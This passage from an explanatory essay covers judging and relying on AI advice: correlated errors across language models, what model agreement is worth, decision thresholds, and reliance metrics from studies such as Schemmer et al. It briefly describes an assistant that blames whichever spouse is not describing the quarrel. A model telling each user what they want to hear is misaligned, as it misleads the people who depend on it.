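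An independent person can notice what the programmer left out of her account. She should tell that person the facts and ask for an opinion before revealing the AI's answer. The firm could ask someone who has run a business in Poland and whose bonus doesn't depend on the expansion. Reviewers have their own blind spots, though, and one who gets all the facts from the programmer hears only her side, just as the AI did.

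### When several models agree

Asking a second AI is quicker than finding a person, but it is a weaker check if both models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in one dataset with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong answers would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the leading assistants may be the least independent of one another.

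The problem is worse for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to expand, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Like the minister's second opinion, a second model's agreement means little if that model isn't independent of the first. If each model is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. That falls to 83% if both are wrong together 15% of the time.

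Agreement among models still has some value. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to grade the reasoning. But on one chemistry problem, all four of the paper's models differed from the answer key in the same way, giving the energy per mole instead of per gram. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that agreement was more informative when the models came from different families.

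### Choosing what to do

The firm has good enough evidence to follow the advice for the Polish trial, provided that its past cases were sound and that the AI also does well where it disagrees with the managers. It doesn't have good enough evidence for the full expansion.

The programmer has no estimate of $p$, so she can't show that the advice to leave meets any threshold. If the advice passes her tests, she can treat it as one opinion, considering its reasons and questions but giving its conclusion no extra weight for sounding confident. If the assistant blames her husband when given her account of the quarrel and blames her when given his, she should set aside its view of who is at fault, though its list of questions for a solicitor may still be useful.

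A council that asks an AI whether to close a women's refuge has to count the harm to women who never chose to consult one. That may make a mistake 99 times as bad as a success is good, and the council would then need the advice to be at least 99% likely to be right. Even 300 past cases without a mistake would barely be enough to establish that. The council can use the AI's estimate of the savings once its staff have checked it, but should set aside any recommendation to close the refuge.

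### Measuring whether people rely on advice appropriately

A firm that uses AI advice regularly can also measure how well its staff tell good advice from bad. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They calculate two rates:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to right advice}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the advice right}}$$

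$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because they can't show whether the person relied on the AI. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

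In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (their AI reliance score) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (a self-reliance score of 71.9%). These similar rates suggest that participants were cautious but hardly able to tell right advice from wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues conclude that they could largely recognise wrong advice. Participants did somewhat better when the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement, switching to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time.

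In a more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations didn't help people resist wrong advice either. People correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of appropriate reliance and lists second opinions and making people think first among the methods that helped. But 20 of the studies tested novices, so the findings may not apply to a firm's specialists.

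Counting right and wrong decisions also treats every mistake as equally serious. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the loss from each mistake. It separates losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by following it in the wrong cases. Managers who follow the AI in half of their disagreements with it may be following it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Telling managers how accurate the AI is could correct how often they follow it, but they would need a better way to judge individual cases to know when to follow it.

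Nobody can calculate these rates for the programmer, because nobody can establish whether the advice about her husband was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome. A person relies on an AI appropriately if she defers to it when it can be expected to do better than she would, and uses her own judgment when it can't. By that standard, the firm may have been right to follow the AI's advice even if its Polish trial loses money. If the programmer leaves her husband only because an untested assistant told her to, she has relied on it too much, even if she ends up happier.
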